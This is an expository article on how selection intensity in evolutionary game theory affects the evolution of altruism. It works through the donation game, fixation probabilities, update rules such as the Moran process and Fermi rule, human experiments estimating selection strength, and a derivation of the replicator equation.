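# Selection intensity and the evolution of altruism: when weak selection helps and when it does not

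## Altruism, selection intensity and the claim that connects them

Selection intensity is a parameter in the mathematical models of evolutionary game theory, a field that treats behaviours as strategies in a game and tracks their frequencies as individuals reproduce or copy each other. The parameter sets how strongly the payoffs that individuals earn from one another affect which behaviours spread. Altruism, behaviour that lowers the actor's payoff and raises the payoffs of others, is one of the field's main puzzles. A common claim is that altruism is most likely to evolve when selection is weak, and that strong selection impedes it.

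The claim matters in practice because much of the theory of altruism assumes weak selection, which makes the equations far easier to solve. If weak selection is also the most favourable setting for altruism, theorists who assume it will rarely miss a situation in which altruism could evolve, but otherwise their results will leave some out.

### The donation game

Biologists define altruism by its consequences, not by intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour benefits other organisms at a cost to itself, with both measured in fitness, the expected number of offspring. By this definition, a sterile worker ant that spends its life tending the queen is maximally altruistic.

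The simplest model of such behaviour is the donation game. Two individuals meet. An altruist pays a cost c and thereby gives the other player a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector does nothing. (Many authors write "cooperator" where this text has "altruist".) With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | Partner is an altruist | Partner is a defector |
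|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2 | −1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 |

A defector earns one unit more than an altruist would against any given partner, but two altruists earn 2 units each, while two defectors earn nothing.

In a large well-mixed population, every individual is equally likely to meet every other. If a share x of the population is altruistic, an altruist earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. For any x, the gap is 1, the cost of the gift, because everyone receives gifts at the same rate but only altruists give them. In a small population the gap is slightly wider because an altruist cannot meet itself. With N individuals it is c + b/(N − 1), or 4/3 in a population of ten.

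Altruists can get ahead only if their gifts go to other altruists more often than they would if individuals met at random. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more likely two interacting individuals are to share a trait than two drawn at random from the population. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, altruists in the donation game earn more than defectors when r × b is greater than c, which here means a relatedness above one third. Shared ancestry is the most familiar source of relatedness. Staying near one's birthplace can also produce it, since neighbours then tend to be kin, which is why groups and networks come up so often in the study of altruism.

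### Drift, fixation and selection intensity

A model needs a rule that converts payoffs into fitness, and selection intensity sets how strongly payoffs affect fitness under that rule. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) uses a common rule in which fitness equals exp(β × payoff), where β is the selection intensity. When β is close to zero, this is almost the same as 1 + β × payoff, and other models start from a linear rule of that kind, with the intensity written δ. Under weak selection, even large differences in game outcomes make only small differences in fitness (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013, *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*). Because β multiplies the payoff, doubling the benefit b and the cost c has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can be interpreted only alongside the payoffs.

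At an intensity of zero, payoffs have no effect, but the population still changes through drift, which is random change in the frequency of a behaviour. Suppose ten individuals live together, and at each step one of them leaves a copy of itself that replaces a randomly chosen member (the Moran process, one of the update rules in the next section). Some lineages die out and others grow by chance, until all ten individuals descend from a single original member, whose type has then reached fixation. Without selection, every original member is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a lone mutant has a fixation probability of 1/10, or 1/N in a population of N. Wang and colleagues, like most of the field, use 1/N as the benchmark, so selection favours a behaviour if it raises that behaviour's fixation probability above 1/N.

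Suppose one of the ten is an altruist and the other nine are defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1. The altruist has an average payoff of −1. Each defector meets the altruist in one of its nine possible pairings, so its average payoff is 1/3. At β = 0.01 the altruist's chance of being the next to reproduce is 9.9 per cent, against 10 per cent with no selection, so its lower payoff hardly matters. At β = 5 the chance is about one in 7,000. Only β, the weight on payoffs, differs between the two cases.

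Both weak and strong selection occur in nature. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, point out that an organism has many traits, so a single new mutation will usually have little effect on its overall reproduction. Their contrasting example is the peppered moth in England. When industrial soot darkened the trees, a moth's colour came to matter more than its other traits, and dark moths proliferated.

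### What Mullon and Lehmann claimed

*The robustness of the weak selection approximation for the evolution of altruism* (Mullon and Lehmann, 2014) contains the clearest published form of the claim. It calls weak selection "the ideal condition for the invasion of altruism" and adds that raising the intensity will impede altruism's emergence. Mullon and Lehmann modelled a population of many small patches, where most offspring stay in the patch of their birth, and calculated whether the lineage of a single altruist would grow or die out at any given intensity.

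Their explanation is that a lone altruist needs luck before it has other altruists to benefit from. Suppose individuals live in patches of two and play the donation game with their neighbour, and let fitness be 1 + δ × payoff, with δ between 0 and 1. Everyone is a defector except one altruist. The altruist's fitness is 1 − δ, its neighbour's is 1 + 3δ, and everyone elsewhere has a fitness of 1. If the altruist's offspring happens to replace the neighbour, the patch holds two altruists, each with a fitness of 1 + 2δ, which is higher than the fitness of individuals elsewhere.

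At δ = 0.01 the lone altruist has a fitness of 0.99 against its neighbour's 1.03, so its offspring can easily replace the neighbour by chance. At δ = 1 a pair of altruists would have three times the fitness of individuals elsewhere, but the pair never forms, because the lone altruist has a fitness of zero and leaves no offspring.

Luck is necessary here but not sufficient, because altruists in the same patch also compete with each other for breeding places. By Mullon and Lehmann's formula, if patches hold two individuals and one offspring in ten disperses, the benefit must exceed about 3.2 times the cost even in the limit of weak selection, so b = 3 and c = 1 is not quite enough.

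They found that moderate increases in intensity change the condition for altruism only slightly, especially when patches are large or migration is frequent. They also expected the claim to hold well beyond their own model, in populations with two sexes or fluctuating numbers and for behaviours that spread by imitation, because in all of these a rare altruist must first overcome selection with the help of chance. Those extensions rest on the verbal argument and one worked cultural example. They were more guarded about cases with more than two competing types, where the ranking of types often differs between weak and strong selection, though even there they expected weak selection to be better for altruists.

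Later work has found that weak selection helps cooperation in some models and hinders it in others. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), players could send each other messages before playing, and in a well-mixed finite population this sustained cooperation only when selection was weak. McAvoy and colleagues studied a star, a network in which one central individual is linked to all the others, and found that weak selection worked against altruists while an intermediate intensity favoured them. They call this a "sweet spot", where chance is strong enough to put altruists in good positions and selection is strong enough to spread them from there.

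A further exception comes from repeated games, in which players can respond to what a partner did before. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations of 500 and 1,000 and found that, over a broad range of mutation rates, they spent most of their time cooperating when selection was fairly strong. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because a player who helps in order to have the favour returned gains by helping. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, argue for that reason that reciprocity is not altruism. The star network is stronger evidence against the claim, because altruists there give up payoff unconditionally.

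### Two readings of "weak selection promotes altruism"

People who repeat the claim can mean either of two things, and a model may bear out one of them and not the other.

On the modest reading, weak selection harms altruism less than strong selection does. In the population of ten, a lone altruist's fixation probability is 9.4 per cent at β = 0.01 and about one in 220,000 at β = 1.

On the ambitious reading, weak selection favours altruism, meaning that an altruist does better than a neutral trait, which has no effect on payoffs. The same population fails this test, because 9.4 per cent is below the neutral 10 per cent. The figure rises towards 10 per cent as the intensity falls to zero but never exceeds it. McAvoy and colleagues state the general result that in well-mixed populations selection never favours cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a class of games that includes the donation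 game. Anyone who reports that weak selection "promotes" altruism in such a population has shown only that drift can mask altruism's disadvantage.

Mullon and Lehmann make an ambitious claim. They asked when an altruist's lineage grows, and found that it can grow in the patches they model if the benefit is large enough relative to the cost. Weak selection makes the range of sufficient benefits as wide as possible.

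When selection is not very weak, "selection favours altruism" can mean more than one thing. McAvoy and colleagues separate two questions that have the same answer when selection is very weak: whether altruists do better at the current intensity than under pure drift, and whether a small further increase in intensity would help them. If altruists do best at an intermediate intensity, then just past that peak they still do better than under drift, but a further increase would not help them. One can also compare altruists with defectors instead of with a neutral trait. If mutations are rare, the population is nearly always all one type, and the long-run share of time it spends all altruist is the altruist's fixation probability divided by the sum of the altruist's and the defector's. Under drift alone, this share is one half.

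### Strong altruism is a different matter from strong selection

The literature also uses "strong" and "weak" to describe altruism itself, which is easy to confuse with the strength of selection. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, use "strong altruism" when the altruist gets no return from its own contribution, and "weak altruism" when its return exceeds the cost. The donation game is strong altruism whether β is 0.01 or 100, because the strength of altruism depends on the payoffs, and β only affects how payoffs are turned into offspring.

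The distinction matters even after a small change to the game. If half of the benefit of 3 goes to the partner and half returns to the altruist, the altruist earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 against a defector, where defecting would have earned it nothing. Against another altruist it earns 2, where a defector would earn 1.5. West and colleagues analyse this same case and call the behaviour "mutual benefit" rather than any kind of altruism, because it raises the actor's own fitness. In a large well-mixed population the behaviour spreads without relying on chance, and stronger selection speeds it up, so a model with payoffs like these cannot test the claim.

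*Evolutionary game theory* (2009) notes that some authors also use "weak selection" for cases where the game strongly affects reproduction but the mutant's strategy is nearly identical to everyone else's. An altruist and a defector in the donation game are as different as two players can be, so only the meaning based on payoffs and their weight applies here.

### The order of a test

To test the claim in a particular model, the steps go in this order:

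1. Write down the payoffs. Confirm that b exceeds c and that the altruist gets no share of the benefit it creates.
2. Choose the update rule, for instance the Moran process or the Fermi rule (in which individuals copy one another), and the formula through which payoffs act on it. Until both are in place, the selection intensity has no definite meaning.
3. Derive the replicator equation, which describes how the altruists' share changes in a very large population, and see whether the intensity alters the direction of change or only its speed.
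4. Check whether payoffs that vary by chance from one meeting to the next alter that result.
5. Calculate the fixation probabilities of a lone altruist and a lone defector in a finite population. Do this over a range of intensities, and compare the altruist's figure with 1/N, with its own value at other intensities, and with the defector's.
6. Put the population into groups and then onto networks, and repeat the calculation. Include intermediate intensities, since a comparison of the two extremes would miss a sweet spot.
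7. Add further strategies, and see whether altruism keeps its rank as the intensity rises.

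## Choosing how strategies spread and how strongly payoffs count

Once the payoffs are specified, a test needs an update rule, which determines who replaces or copies whom, and a formula for how payoffs affect that rule. The main conclusion of *Evolutionary game theory* is that results in the field lack generality, because details of this kind can change them qualitatively.

### Update rules

In the Moran process, an individual's chance of being the next to reproduce is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population, and its offspring replaces a random member. If there are i altruists among N individuals, and f_A and f_D are the fitnesses of an altruist and a defector, then:

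- the number of altruists rises by one with probability i f_A / (i f_A + (N − i) f_D) × (N − i)/N
- it falls by one with probability (N − i) f_D / (i f_A + (N − i) f_D) × i/N

In the earlier population of ten, the lone altruist earns −1 on average and each defector earns 1/3. If fitness is exp(β × payoff) and β = 0.1, then in each step the number of altruists rises from one to two with probability 8.0 per cent and falls to zero with probability 9.1 per cent. Otherwise, an individual replaces one of its own type and the number stays at one.

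Under the Fermi rule, two random individuals compare payoffs, and one copies the other with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff advantage of the other)). The formula comes from statistical physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. In the same population at β = 0.1, when a defector and the altruist are paired, the defector copies the altruist 46.7 per cent of the time, and the altruist copies the defector 53.3 per cent of the time. At β = 5, the defector copies the altruist about once in 790 such meetings.

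Under linear pairwise imitation, an individual copies another with probability 1/2 + (δ/2) × (other's payoff − own payoff)/D, where D is the largest payoff difference the game allows and δ lies between 0 and 1. In this game D is 4, the gap between a defector who receives a gift and the altruist who gave it. A defector copies the altruist 48.3 per cent of the time at δ = 0.1 and still does so 33.3 per cent of the time at δ = 1, so the rule cannot produce very strong selection in this game.

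Under all of these rules the less successful type sometimes gains. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) point out in *Universality of weak selection* that if individuals copied only those who earned more, chance would affect how long the process took but not its direction. A lone mutant would then have a fixation probability of either 0 or 1, and there would be no weak-selection limit to study.

### From payoff to fitness

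The Moran process also needs a payoff-to-fitness map. Besides the exponential map, exp(β × payoff), two linear maps are common. In 1 + δ × payoff, everyone has a baseline fitness of 1 and the game adds to it or subtracts from it. In 1 − δ + δ × payoff, fitness is a weighted average of the baseline and the payoff, so that at δ = 1 the game is all that counts. For the lone altruist among nine defectors, an intensity of 0.1 gives:

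| Map | Altruist's fitness | Defector's fitness | Defector's divided by altruist's | Intensity at which the altruist's fitness reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + δ × payoff | 0.900 | 1.033 | 1.148 | 1 |
| 1 − δ + δ × payoff | 0.800 | 0.933 | 1.167 | 0.5 |
| exp(β × payoff) | 0.905 | 1.034 | 1.143 | never |

The linear maps give negative fitness when payoffs are sufficiently negative. For example, if b = 30, c = 10 and fitness is 1 + δ × payoff with δ = 0.2, the lone altruist has a payoff of −10 and a fitness of −1. Each defector has a fitness of 1.67, and the formula for the altruist's chance of reproducing gives a meaningless −7 per cent. To prevent this, a modeller has to cap δ at a value that depends on the payoffs. With the exponential map, the chance is 0.8 per cent.

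### Five conditions that leave only the exponential map

McAvoy and colleagues asked which map a modeller should use when selection is not weak, and set out five conditions:

1. Fitness is never negative, whatever the payoff.
2. A higher payoff never lowers fitness.
3. A small change in payoff never makes fitness jump.
4. Selection intensity multiplies the payoff before the conversion, so that fitness depends only on intensity × payoff.
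5. Adding the same amount to the payoff of every competitor leaves each one's chance of reproducing unchanged.

Only the exponential map meets all five conditions. If F is the map and two competitors have payoffs u and v, the fifth condition gives F(u + K)/F(v + K) = F(u)/F(v) for any amount K added to both payoffs. Setting v = 0 gives F(u + K) = F(u) × F(K)/F(0). Adding payoffs therefore multiplies fitnesses, and the only continuous functions with that property are exponentials, F(u) = F(0) × exp(αu). The second condition makes α zero or positive. The constant F(0) cancels whenever two fitnesses compete, and α only rescales the intensity β, so fitness can be written as exp(β × payoff).

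The map 1 + δ × payoff meets the fourth condition but fails the first and the fifth. At δ = 0.5, a defector's fitness in the population of ten is 2.33 times the lone altruist's. If all ten individuals receive 10 extra units of payoff, the ratio drops to 1.12, although the game is unchanged. Under the exponential map at the same intensity, the ratio is 1.95 with or without the extra payoff.

The argument depends on the fifth condition, which McAvoy and colleagues say need not hold in every population. An animal below some minimum intake may be unable to breed, in which case an equal gain for everyone changes who can compete. Each further unit of payoff may also add less to fitness. They defend the condition by arguing that a modeller can reasonably ignore the background payoff that everyone shares when one new behaviour competes with the status quo. They derived the map for competition over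 reproduction. If selection acts on survival instead, a similar argument makes the chance of dying proportional to exp(−β × payoff).

The choice between the linear and exponential maps affects Mullon and Lehmann's explanation of why strong selection impedes altruism. In the patch of two described earlier, the lone altruist left no offspring at δ = 1 because its linear fitness was zero. With the exponential map at β = 1, its fitness is 0.37 against its neighbour's 20.1, so it wins a direct contest for one breeding place about one time in 56. Pairs of altruists therefore form only rarely, but once formed they have a large advantage over individuals elsewhere. Strong selection still impedes altruism under the exponential map, but does not block it completely as it does under the linear map.

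### What "weak" is measured against

Since β multiplies payoffs, scaling every payoff by ten has the same effect as scaling β by ten, and an intensity of 1.2 per euro equals 0.012 per euro cent. This equivalence fails for the form 1 − δ + δ × payoff, because there δ also shrinks the baseline.

Whether a given intensity counts as weak also depends on population size. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, define weak selection as β much smaller than 1/N, because a lone mutant must spread through the whole population one step at a time, and its disadvantage compounds at each step. The total effect depends roughly on β × payoff gap × N. An intensity of 0.01 barely harms a lone altruist in the population of ten. In a well-mixed population of 1,000 with the same β, b and c, the altruist's chance of fixation is about one in 2.25 million, against one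 in 1,000 for a neutral mutant. Traulsen and Nowak illustrated their model with a simulation of 50 individuals at β = 1, which is fifty times 1/N and therefore not weak selection by their definition.

Wild and Traulsen (2007), in *The different limits of weak selection and the evolutionary dynamics of finite populations*, contrast this limit with the other limit called weak selection, in which strategies are nearly identical. Suppose individuals can give any fraction of the full gift, and a mutant gives 51 per cent while everyone else gives 50 per cent. In the population of ten, mutants earn less than the others by one hundredth of the usual gap of 4/3, however many mutants there are. With the exponential map, this contest at β = 1 is identical to the contest between full altruists and full defectors at β = 0.01.

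The two limits therefore agree for the donation game, but only because its costs and benefits add up. If two gifts together are worth more than the sum of each alone, the advantage of full altruists over full defectors depends heavily on how common each strategy is, and lowering β does not change that. The difference in payoff between a 50 per cent giver and a 51 per cent giver hardly depends on how common each is. A result derived for nearly identical strategies therefore may not hold for altruists and defectors in such a game.

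### Why most rules agree when selection is weak

A lone altruist's fixation probability in a well-mixed population depends on the chance of losing an altruist divided by the chance of gaining one, for each number of altruists. In the Moran process this ratio is f_D/f_A. In a copying process it is the probability that an altruist copies a defector divided by the probability that a defector copies an altruist. Near β = 0 any smooth rule is close to a straight line, so only its slope there affects the ratio.

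In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu and colleagues derived the fixation probability for a general copying rule g and a general fitness map f whose baseline value is 1. To first order in β, it is 1/N + β × s × K, where K depends only on the game and the population size. The rule affects this probability only through s, which is 2g′(0)/g(0) for copying and f′(0) for the Moran process, so a steeper rule has the same effect as a larger β. For the donation game, K is −(N − 1)/(2N) × (c + b/(N − 1)), which is −0.6 in the population of ten.

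The value of s is 1 for the Fermi rule and for all three maps in the table above. For linear pairwise imitation with D = 4 it is 1/2, so δ must be twice β for a fair comparison. With that adjustment, the altruist's fixation probability in the population of ten, in per cent, is:

| β | Fermi rule, or Moran process with exp(β × payoff) | Moran process with 1 + β × payoff | Linear pairwise imitation with δ = 2β |
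|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.41 | 9.41 | 9.41 |
| 0.1 | 5.11 | 5.32 | 5.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0 | δ out of range |

At β = 0.01 the rules give indistinguishable results. The first-order formula, 0.1 − 0.6β, gives 9.4 per cent at β = 0.01 but −20 per cent at β = 0.5. All the columns fall as β rises and stay below the neutral 10 per cent, so in this population the modest reading of the claim holds under every rule and the ambitious reading fails.

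The agreement has exceptions even when selection is weak. Wu and colleagues constructed one by setting fitness to 1 + (β × payoff)³. This curve is flat at zero, so the terms in β and β² both vanish and the general formula does not apply. The one-third rule, a standard result for games in which the best choice is to do what most others do, then fails. It states that selection favours a lone mutant in a large population if its strategy becomes the better one before it makes up a third of the population. The cubic map is artificial and unlike anything in common models. A more practical limit is that the universality result covers only well-mixed populations. On networks, the order of births and deaths can decide whether altruism spreads even when selection is weak.

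### Where the rules part company

At second order in β, the copying rules still agree with each other once β is rescaled, but Moran processes do not. Their results now depend on the curvature of the fitness map as well as its slope, and on the payoffs themselves as well as the differences between them. The exponential map is an exception because its curvature term cancels.

Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014, *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*) looked for a Moran process and a copying process that give the same fixation probability in every game and at every intensity. The ratios described above must then be equal, so f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x) for all x and y. The right-hand side depends only on x − y, so the left-hand side must too, which requires f to be exponential. If the probabilities of copying in the two directions also add up to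 1, g must be the Fermi rule.

Two separate arguments therefore lead to the exponential map. McAvoy and colleagues reached it by requiring that shared wealth not matter, and Wu and colleagues by requiring that births and copying give the same result. The mathematics is the same in both because shared wealth already has no effect under the Fermi rule.

A modeller can avoid this restriction by letting the copier respond to both payoffs instead of only their difference. Any increasing, positive fitness map f then has a matching copying rule, in which the probability of copying is f(other)/(f(own) + f(other)). Someone who has good reason to use 1 + δ × payoff can therefore still build an equivalent copying model, as long as δ is small enough to keep fitness positive.

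Populations change at different speeds under the exponential Moran process and the Fermi rule, even though the two are matched. At β = 1, with one altruist among ten, the number of altruists is 3.8 times as likely to fall to zero as to rise to two under both rules. But the expected loss of altruists per step is 0.072 under the Moran process and 0.052 under the Fermi rule. This difference matters when one derives the replicator equation from either rule.

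The Fermi rule and the exponential Moran process are the safest choices for testing the claim over the full range of selection intensities. They work for any payoffs and any β, and they give the same result for which strategy takes over. With a linear map, part of the apparent effect of strong selection may come from fitness approaching zero.

### How strongly payoffs count for people

Experiments can test whether real selection intensities are weak. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured β in a laboratory game with 400 biology students recruited at three German universities. Each group of 16 students was placed on a 4 × 4 grid whose edges wrapped around, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students chose either to cooperate or to defect with all four neighbours, then saw what those neighbours had chosen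 and earned. Students kept their winnings. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten.

When two cooperators met, each earned €0.30, and two defectors earned €0.10 each. A defector who met a cooperator earned €0.40, and the cooperator earned nothing. This is the donation game where b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, with €0.10 added to every payoff, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is the same as in the running example.

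Traulsen and colleagues analysed the 4,315 decisions in the fixed groups where at least one neighbour had made the opposite choice. They compared each student's payoff with that of the best-earning such neighbour and fitted the Fermi formula to the switches, which gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro. Cooperating with four neighbours cost a student €0.40 a round, and a payoff gap of that size raises the probability of switching from 50 to 62 per cent. In the running example's units, where the cost is 1, the estimate becomes 1.20 × 0.40, or about 0.5.

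That is not weak selection by the usual standard, because multiplying it by the 16 members of a group gives about 8, far above 1. The rules in the table above give quite different results at β = 0.5. Traulsen and colleagues similarly concluded that analytical results for weak selection may not always apply at such an intensity.

When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two types separately, they got selection intensities of 0.67 for cooperators and 0.99 for defectors. At equal payoffs, the fitted curves give cooperators a 53 per cent chance of switching and defectors a 31 per cent chance. The Fermi rule has no such asymmetry. Some students also switched when they had no other strategy to copy. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, 28 per cent of cooperators and 25 per cent of defectors changed anyway, although the cooperators' figure rests on only 45 cases.

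Random switching on that scale is a problem for both the theory and the estimate. Fixation probabilities describe populations in which new behaviours are rare enough for one to take over or vanish before the next appears. In a group of 16 where about a quarter of the members switch for no visible reason, new behaviours appear too often for that. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined at much the same rate whether neighbours were fixed or changing. A simulation with imitation and a high rate of random choice reproduced the decline.

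### Do people copy successful neighbours at all?

Fitting β assumes that people respond to payoffs by copying, but the evidence for that is mixed. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data from the same 400 students. About 75 per cent of choices matched the previous choice of the best-earning neighbour. This does not necessarily show imitation, because defectors nearly always earned the most, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. When they shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, so that no real imitation was possible, the match was only slightly lower, though the difference was statistically significant.

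*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* describes the same problem in another experiment on a grid. More than 70 per cent of actions there were consistent with copying the best neighbour, but many would match by chance because there were only two actions to choose from. Simulations in which everyone copied the best neighbour ended with either no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, and the experiment produced neither outcome.

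Grujić and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores payoffs, called moody conditional cooperation. Under this rule, the more neighbours cooperated in the last round, the more likely a player who also cooperated is to do so again, and the less likely a player who defected is to cooperate. The students' choices showed this pattern. Selection intensity in the sense of the Fermi formula does not apply to players who follow such a rule, because their neighbours' earnings do not affect their decisions.

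The most direct test is to hide the payoffs. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people played 50 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid, with payoffs equivalent to b = 5 and c = 1. Eighty of them saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and 64 saw only the choices. In both conditions cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds, and the distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly. Individual decisions did differ, in that people who could see earnings switched more readily when a neighbour was earning more, especially when the gap was large, and cooperated somewhat less.

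This is reasonable evidence that payoffs count when people can see them. It also suggests that copying has little effect on overall cooperation, at least in groups of this size. The regression that found lower cooperation treats each person's 50 decisions as independent, so its very small p-values overstate the certainty of that result.

Some theorists have stopped using imitation for certain settings. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* models people who play different games with different partners. A strategy that works well for one player may work badly for another, so the paper replaces pairwise imitation with introspection dynamics, in which a random player reconsiders its own strategy. Selection intensity can still appear in such models, where it measures how reliably people recognise a better option for themselves.

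### Fitting the intensity to the ultimatum game

Researchers can also infer selection intensity indirectly, by finding the value that makes a simulated population behave like people. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) did this in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. In experiments, average offers are 30 to 50 per cent of the sum, and the average minimum that people accept is 20 to 35 per cent.

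Rand and colleagues simulated 100 individuals under a Moran process with the exponential map. Each individual had an offer and a minimum demand, and mutants received random values for both. Under strong selection, offers and demands fell towards zero, and as the intensity approached zero, both averaged about half the sum being divided. A range of intermediate intensities reproduced the experimental averages. This range shifted upward with the mutation rate, because stronger selection is needed to offset the randomness that mutation adds. The method therefore identifies combinations of intensity and mutation rate that fit the data, but cannot estimate either one alone.

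Rand and colleagues also tested one prediction on 140 people recruited online. Participants who said it was less clear who around them was successful, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker selection, made higher offers (p = 0.016) and higher demands (p = 0.029). Both results are in the direction the model predicts, but one survey question about daily life is a very indirect measure of selection strength, β.

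Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the model's fit to experimental averages is weak evidence about selection. Mutants drawn at random between 0 and 1 average one half, so mutation pushes offers and demands up while selection pushes them down. Lowering the intensity of selection can therefore place the average anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and the experimental averages happen to lie in that range. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutants to within 0.1 of their parents, which removes most of the upward bias, reaching the same averages took even weaker selection.

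They also compared the whole distribution of minimum demands with the data. Both versions of the model predict that demands near zero are the most common and higher demands steadily rarer, but laboratory experiments do not show that pattern. Their objection is convincing, because a parameter that can produce any average in the relevant range will match the observed average whether or not the model is right. The students' switching decisions are better evidence on selection intensity, because there β had to account for how the probability of switching changed with the payoff gap.

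## Deriving the replicator equation from imitation in a finite population

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Theorists often assume the equation from the start, for an infinitely large population, but to see where selection intensity enters, one has to derive it from individuals who copy each other. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) derives it for linear pairwise imitation and for the Moran process, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) derives it for the Fermi rule.

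### The chance of gaining or losing one altruist

Suppose a well-mixed population of N individuals contains i altruists, a share x = i/N. Each individual earns the average payoff from meeting all the others, so an altruist's payoff minus a defector's is the gap found earlier, Δ = −c − b/(N − 1), for every i.

In each step, one random individual compares its payoff with that of another and may copy it. The number of altruists rises by one if the first individual is a defector, the second is an altruist, and the first copies the second. The chance of drawing such a pair is x(1 − x). The number falls by one if an altruist draws a defector and copies it, and the chance of drawing that pair is also x(1 − x). Under the Fermi rule, the two probabilities are therefore:

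- one more altruist: T+ = x(1 − x) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))
- one fewer altruist: T− = x(1 − x) × 1/(1 + exp(βΔ))

With five altruists among ten individuals, b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, Δ is −4/3. The number of altruists rises with probability 11.7 per cent, falls with probability 13.3 per cent, and otherwise stays at five.

### Expected change and variance

A generation is N steps, so each individual gets one chance to copy on average. Each step changes the share x by at most 1/N. Over a generation, the expected change in x is close to T+ − T−, and its variance is close to (T+ + T−)/N.

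Both expressions simplify under the Fermi rule. The two copying probabilities add up to 1, and their difference is tanh(βΔ/2). The function tanh(z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is almost equal to z when z is small. This gives:

- expected change per generation: x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2)
- variance per generation: x(1 − x)/N

The variance formula leaves out the square of the expected change. Subtracting it would lower the variance by at most a quarter under very strong selection, and by about 0.1 per cent in the example of ten individuals.

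Together, the two terms form a stochastic differential equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N) × ξ

Here ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance one. In the population of five altruists and five defectors at β = 0.1, the altruists' share is expected to fall by 1.7 percentage points in a generation, while the standard deviation from chance alone is about 16 points, so drift is far more important than selection in that population.

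The noise term does not depend on the payoffs because the two copying probabilities always add up to 1. Villegas and Meloni (2026) point this out in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, where they derive the same equation for populations that play a mixture of two-player and three-player games. The noise vanishes when x is 0 or 1 because a population of one type has nobody different to copy.

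Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert derived their equations more formally. They wrote an equation for how the probability of having i altruists changes from one step to the next, replaced i by the share x, and expanded the result in powers of 1/N. The leading terms are the expected change and the noise. They compared the equations with simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, averaging over a million runs. The gap between the simulated mean and the prediction for an infinite population shrank in proportion to 1/N.

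### Letting the population grow

As N grows, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The payoff gap Δ also approaches −c, because in a very large population it no longer matters that an altruist cannot meet itself. The limit for the Fermi rule is:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2)

This is not yet the replicator equation. The average payoff in the population is x times the altruist's payoff plus 1 − x times the defector's, so an altruist's payoff minus the average equals (1 − x)Δ. The replicator equation is therefore dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ. When β is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, and the Fermi rule gives:

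dx/dt = (β/2) × x(1 − x)Δ

The factor β/2 only sets the unit of time. The approximation fails when β is large, which is why *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) describes the Fermi process as an update rule that does not reproduce the standard replicator equation in the deterministic limit. With c = 1, the replicator equation overstates the speed of change by 8 per cent at β = 1. At β = 5 it overstates the speed by a factor of 2.5, because tanh cannot exceed 1.

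Linear pairwise imitation gives the replicator equation at every permitted selection intensity δ. The two copying probabilities differ by δΔ/D, where D is the largest payoff difference the game allows, and dx/dt = (δ/D) × x(1 − x)Δ follows without approximation. This rule is a good choice for anyone who wants a finite population that corresponds exactly to the standard equation.

### The adjusted equation from the Moran process

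With f_A and f_D again the fitnesses of an altruist and a defector, and F the average fitness of the population, the same steps for the Moran process lead to:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_D)/F

This is the adjusted replicator equation, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1982. He asked whether it or the standard version describes evolution better, and Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert answered that the choice depends entirely on how individuals replace or copy one another.

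Dividing by F makes a population change quickly when its members do badly on average and slowly when they do well. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) explain in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that the division leaves every equilibrium and its stability unchanged, since F is always positive. They also note that F is nearly constant under weak selection, so the dynamics reduce to the standard replicator equation, but with change twice as fast as under the Fermi rule.

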